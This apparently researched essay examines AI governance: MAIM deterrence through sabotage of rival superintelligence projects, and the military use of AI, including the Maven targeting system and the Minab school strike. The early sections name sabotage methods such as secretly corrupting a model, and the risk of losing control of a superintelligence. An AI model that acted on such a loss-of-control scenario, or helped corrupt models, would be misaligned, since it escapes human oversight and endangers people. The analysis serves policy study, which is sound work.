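*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a much harsher threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of the superintelligence and could dominate everyone else if it kept control.

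*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each side expects the other to sabotage an attempt to build superintelligence, neither has much reason to try. The paper warns that a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

The threat of sabotage has an advantage over sanctions because successful sabotage takes away the cheat's gain. The penalty needed to deter cheating then falls back to the lower of the two figures in the formula. Sabotage also requires no treaty or vote, so a veto can't block it. But it can only stop a project that looks threatening, and it can't make a developer report an accident or test a model properly.

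*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists methods of sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage may only delay a determined government.

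The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. During the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been unmistakable. MAIM requires a state to attack before its rival develops superintelligence, and there may be no obvious moment when an ordinary training run becomes an attempt to do so. A state could therefore act too late, or act too early and start a conflict over an ordinary AI system. Defenders can answer that governments could agree in advance on warning signs, such as training runs above a certain size, and that even an uncertain threat may make a rival cautious. But agreeing on those signs would require some of the negotiation that MAIM seems to avoid.

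*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Both conditions are doubtful, because a site with 1,000 chips is hard to find and destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights elsewhere. The developer could resume from its last saved copy as soon as it found other chips.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic, arguing that mutual deterrence would be better than a race because it would slow both sides. It notes that supporters of MAIM treat physical attack as a last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks, but warns that these milder methods could stop working if AI improved surveillance and computer security. Developers already have good reasons to protect their models from theft, and the same protection would keep out foreign saboteurs. A government that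 wanted to stop a rival might then have only missile strikes left. Like the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft, such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival might reasonably doubt that anyone would order it.

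## Whether any arrangement reaches military use

Most civilian arrangements on AI do not cover armies' use of it to direct force. A separate set of declarations and talks deals with military AI, but it has so far produced no binding rule specific to the technology.

Four cases show where the gaps are:

- A model reads intelligence reports and recommends buildings to attack, and an officer decides whether to approve each one.
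- A drone loses contact with its operator, selects a vehicle and attacks it without asking anyone.
- A team of AI agents breaks into the control system of an enemy's power grid.
- A model judges whether a missile warning is genuine and advises a president who has minutes to decide on a nuclear response.

### How civilian rules leave out armed forces

The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not apply to "matters relating to national defence", so it sets no conditions on an army's model. Under a separate clause, a government "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, such as those of an intelligence agency, but it must still act consistently with international law and respect democratic institutions.

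The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a company sells the same document-reading system to hospitals and an army, it must make the system comply with the Act because the system also has a civilian purpose. The army doesn't have to comply when it uses the system to recommend targets. The Act would not apply to a separate version built only for the army.

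The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for serious risks, among other duties. These duties should still apply to a model on general sale, even if an army buys it. The army may benefit from those tests, but they would not measure how often the model mistakes a school for a barracks.

Both exclusions have more to do with the two organisations' powers than with AI. The Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute puts national defence outside its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so negotiators would have needed a different forum to cover military use.

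Most other arrangements have a similar gap. Meltzer left national security to other forums, and the UN's scientific panel and China's new AI organisation deal only with civilian AI. MIRI's draft treaty is the main exception, because its limits on training would apply to armies as well as companies, but it would do little to restrict how armies use existing models.

### One model in offices and armies

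A foundation model can summarise sales reports or intercepted messages with the same weights. The clearest example of military use is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) explains that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the defence budget.

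Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Iran's accusation that American forces used both products. Iran is a party to the war, so its accusation is weak evidence by itself. The evidence about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, is better because it comes from the US government. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration told a federal court it had used Musk's AI to support strikes on Iran. The administration was defending a Musk data centre in a lawsuit at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise how useful the AI was.

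A supplier can set limits in its contract, but a government can find another supplier. The day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Even that ban would have allowed Claude to recommend targets to an officer. The developer of an open-weight model has even less influence, since an army can download the model and run it in secret.

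### What already applies to the four cases

The laws of war apply whatever tools an army uses. Commanders must distinguish between civilians and combatants, do what is feasible to verify a target, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander who ignores these duties can't avoid responsibility by blaming software. But the laws do not specify how long an officer must spend reviewing a software recommendation or what evidence the officer must see.

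| Case | Most relevant arrangements | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on targets | Laws of war; 2023 political declaration | Possible investigation for war crimes; no penalty under the declaration |
| Weapon that selects targets itself | Laws of war; UN talks on specific rules | Possible investigation for war crimes; no penalty specific to autonomy |
| Cyber operation | UN Charter; laws of war during a conflict; voluntary UN norms | Public blame, sanctions or countermeasures by the injured state |
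| Nuclear command | 2024 US-China statement | None stated |

The cyber norms UN members endorsed in 2015 include a promise not to damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. They apply to attacks by AI agents as much as to attacks by human hackers. But the injured state first has to work out who was responsible and, if agents carried out the attack, whether anyone ordered it. The US-China incident channel could help with that question if both governments were willing to use it for military operations.

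### Declarations on military AI

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

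The declaration fits the case of target advice well because it covers not only weapons but also software that informs decisions. But it is not legally binding, and it doesn't provide for inspections or a body to hear complaints. The February version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support, including that of the United States and China. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including both of them, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

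President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this point. The statement binds neither country, and no outsider could verify compliance without access to some of the most secret systems either government has.

It is also narrow, because a president who orders a launch after a model wrongly reports incoming missiles still makes the decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Human control helped because Petrov was willing to doubt the system, which a rule about who makes the final decision does not ensure.

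### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding accord, but governments didn't decide whether it would be binding.

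News outlets described the result differently. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasises the aim of regulation but also quotes a diplomat who said that military powers had imposed many obstacles. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, calls the result a postponement and reports that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking because Russia blocked formal negotiations. The two accounts are compatible, because experts now have to draft a text but governments have not promised to turn it into a treaty.

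Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed going straight to negotiations. The United States had suggested taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

The convention works by consensus, so one country could still block the text in 2028. If adopted, a binding protocol would apply only to countries that accepted it, and would take effect six months after the twentieth country did so. The convention also has no inspectors. A state whose drone attacked a vehicle by itself will therefore face no penalty specific to autonomous weapons for at least two years, and may not face one even after that.

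Even a strong protocol would probably cover only weapons such as drones. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), points out that the UN talks concentrate on weapons. This leaves out generative AI that is not considered a weapon but can still affect the course of a conflict, such as a model that recommends targets or assesses a missile warning.

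### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent's report that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions appears to cover more than nuclear weapons. How much more depends on which of his sentences one relies on. AsiaOne quotes three from the same interview, in which "SI" (super intelligence) means AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
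- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first would forbid the drone's attack on a single vehicle. The second might not, because attacking one vehicle is hardly a major action. The third would allow a president to order an invasion and let drones choose every target, since a human launched the operation. A cyberattack on a power grid would fall under the second and third only if the two governments regarded it as major.

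China's account of the meeting doesn't confirm any of the three. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control of AI but did not mention military decisions. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi had already used that phrase in September, so his November remark is poor evidence of a new military commitment.

Bessent may still be right despite the silence, because leaders may agree in private on something that one of them prefers not to publish. But China could easily deny a promise that only an American official has described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

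### Measures from the 2023 workshop

Confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary, could reduce the risk of misunderstanding or accidental conflict without any agreement on what armies may do. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on these measures with participants from companies, universities, think tanks and government. The participants left cyber operations to other forums.

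Shoker and colleagues illustrate the problem with the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its Aegis combat system, then the most advanced of its kind, misidentified the plane as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, correctly judged that it was civilian, but he assumed Aegis was more reliable and kept his assessment to himself. Aegis later corrected its identification, but the Vincennes crew kept to the first reading. Today's models could make it even harder to tell whether a person or a machine caused an attack.

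| Measure | Main limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A rival may not answer | Partly adopted by the United States and China |
| Incident sharing | No agreed definition of an incident | Governments and companies promised in Paris to share warnings |
| System cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results | Outsiders can't easily check them | Common for commercial models |
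| Watermarks and records of where content came from | Users can remove many watermarks | Industry standards and some national laws, including China's |
| Joint red teaming, in which people look for a model's weaknesses | Rivals may not trust each other enough | Joint tests among partner governments; testing is on the US-China agenda |
| Table-top exercises, which rehearse a crisis | Hard to organise between rivals | The US-China announcements mention none |
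| Sharing data sets and tests | Export laws restrict information about weapons | Shared guidance from the network of testing institutes |

These measures have spread mainly where companies could adopt them alone or friendly governments could work together. The exception is the hotline, which the United States and China agreed to set up at their September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

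A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and China's military has not always done so. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, it refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to his Chinese counterpart. Some researchers told the Christian Science Monitor that Chinese officers think such contacts make American military activity seem normal. Another thought the officers feared blame for passing on bad news. If fear of blame is the reason, rehearsals might help by showing officers that reporting a problem does not end their careers.

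Another suggestion in the proceedings could make the Shenzhen understanding more concrete. Governments could publish which uses of military AI need special approval and which officials must give it. This would reveal little about the technology. For example, if both governments named the rank of officer who must approve an attack proposed by AI, each could at least ask the other whether an officer of that rank had approved it.

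### Maven and the Minab school

The war with Iran is a practical test of "human involvement". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though officers may have had much longer to examine each one, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war. Even so, former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up.

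On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

#### What UN investigators found

A fact-finding mission of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022 examined the strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission reported that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

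Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from a target at a nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. This is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

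*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission did not find that Americans knew they were attacking a school. Its conclusion concerns the duty to verify a target and doesn't depend on whether a person or a program first suggested the building.

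#### What press reports add

The claims about Maven come mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes summarises their account. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

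Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the decision. He did not take part in the operation, so this is an informed opinion.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation of the Iran school strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November, but the Pentagon still had not published the findings by 26 November.

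#### What the companies and the US government say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but outsiders can't refute the claim without the Pentagon's records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. His uncertainty suggests that a developer may know little about how a military uses its model.

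The White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's findings and attacked the Human Rights Council, from which the administration had withdrawn. In the responses the Associated Press quoted, neither gave a different account of how the missiles came to hit the school.

#### Whether a human was involved enough

If Petraeus is right, the Minab strike complied with all three versions of the Shenzhen understanding, because a person made the decision and the United States could truthfully say so. In that case, all three versions are too weak to prevent a similar strike.

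AI may not have been the main cause. An out-of-date record can mislead a human planner just as easily. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. However, a system that turns old records into recommendations within minutes leaves less time to notice a mistake. It can also make a doubtful record look like fresh analysis.

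Because "involvement" could mean a single click, a stronger standard would specify what the human has to do. It could require the officer to see when someone last checked the record, compare it with a recent image and write down a reason for approving the strike. Investigators could check afterwards whether the officer had followed these steps. The officer would also need enough time and the authority to refuse. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* makes the related point that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

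Enforcement is also lacking. The UN mission's report is not legally binding, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter, and the United States can veto a referral. American military courts could try those responsible, but only if the US government brought charges.

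Hudson proposes a different consequence for grave civilian harm. The army would have to pause the system, let independent auditors examine what happened and account for it publicly. An army at war would resist pausing a system that, by Hudson's account, supported almost all of its strikes. It might accept a narrower rule that stopped recommendations from the faulty database, or for the same type of building, until someone had rechecked the records.

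### A ban, voluntary norms or no new limits

#### A binding ban

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that only a person can be held responsible for a killing. A court can try a commander who chose a target, but if a drone selected it, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each blame one of the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and restricting the rest.

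The best precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted in 1995 under the same UN convention, before the weapons were widely used. The United States, Russia and China all accepted it. But those lasers were of fairly little use to armies. Autonomy is much more valuable, because a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link.

The history of landmines is less encouraging. After the UN convention failed to produce a full ban, willing governments wrote their own treaty in 1997, and most countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty among willing states can still make a weapon less acceptable and discourage companies from selling it, but members may abandon it when they feel threatened.

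Violations would also be hard to prove. A drone that needs an operator's approval one day might, after a software update, attack by itself the next. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon, but experts disputed the description. Supporters can reply that states could keep records of each attack for investigators, although a state that had broken the rules might well refuse to hand them over.

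A ban limited to weapons would not have covered the strike at Minab if an officer approved the target. Campaigners who want to prevent such strikes also need rules on AI that recommends targets.

#### Voluntary norms

Shoker and colleagues argue that voluntary measures suit a fast-changing technology. Fewer parties need to negotiate, governments risk less by joining, and they can revise or drop a measure that doesn't work. A small step can later become a formal rule. Rivals can also cooperate on safety tests without sharing research that would make their models more capable.

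The usual objection is that armies will ignore a voluntary norm when it becomes inconvenient, and the Minab reports support this. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration, which calls for training against automation bias, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, some US staff trusted Maven too much. The declaration had no complaints procedure.

Defenders of voluntary norms can answer that norms often work through training and manuals, which change slowly, and that one failure doesn't show how many mistakes the norms prevented. Those points are fair, but without published investigations nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether the norms prevent mistakes. The case for voluntary norms would be stronger if governments promised to publish an account of each serious failure. Governments would also need to keep signing up, and support at the military AI summits has fallen.

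#### No new limits

Some governments do not want to restrict weapons that an enemy may build anyway. Shoker and colleagues cite the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which in 2021 advised France to continue research into autonomy so that it could counter enemy weapons and defend its troops and population. Speed can also save lives in defence. When dozens of missiles are attacking a ship, the crew may have no time to ask an officer about each one, and navies have for decades used automatic guns to shoot them down.

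Advocates add that AI could make attacks more accurate. A system that compared every proposed target with recent images might have detected children at the Minab school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but armies can do that while still requiring a person to approve each strike. The benefit also depends on what commanders use the system for. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, says that armies mainly use targeting systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

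Fear of a rival is a better reason to study autonomous weapons than to use them without restriction. The French committee itself drew this distinction when it supported research and accepted some autonomous functions under human command, but advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons.
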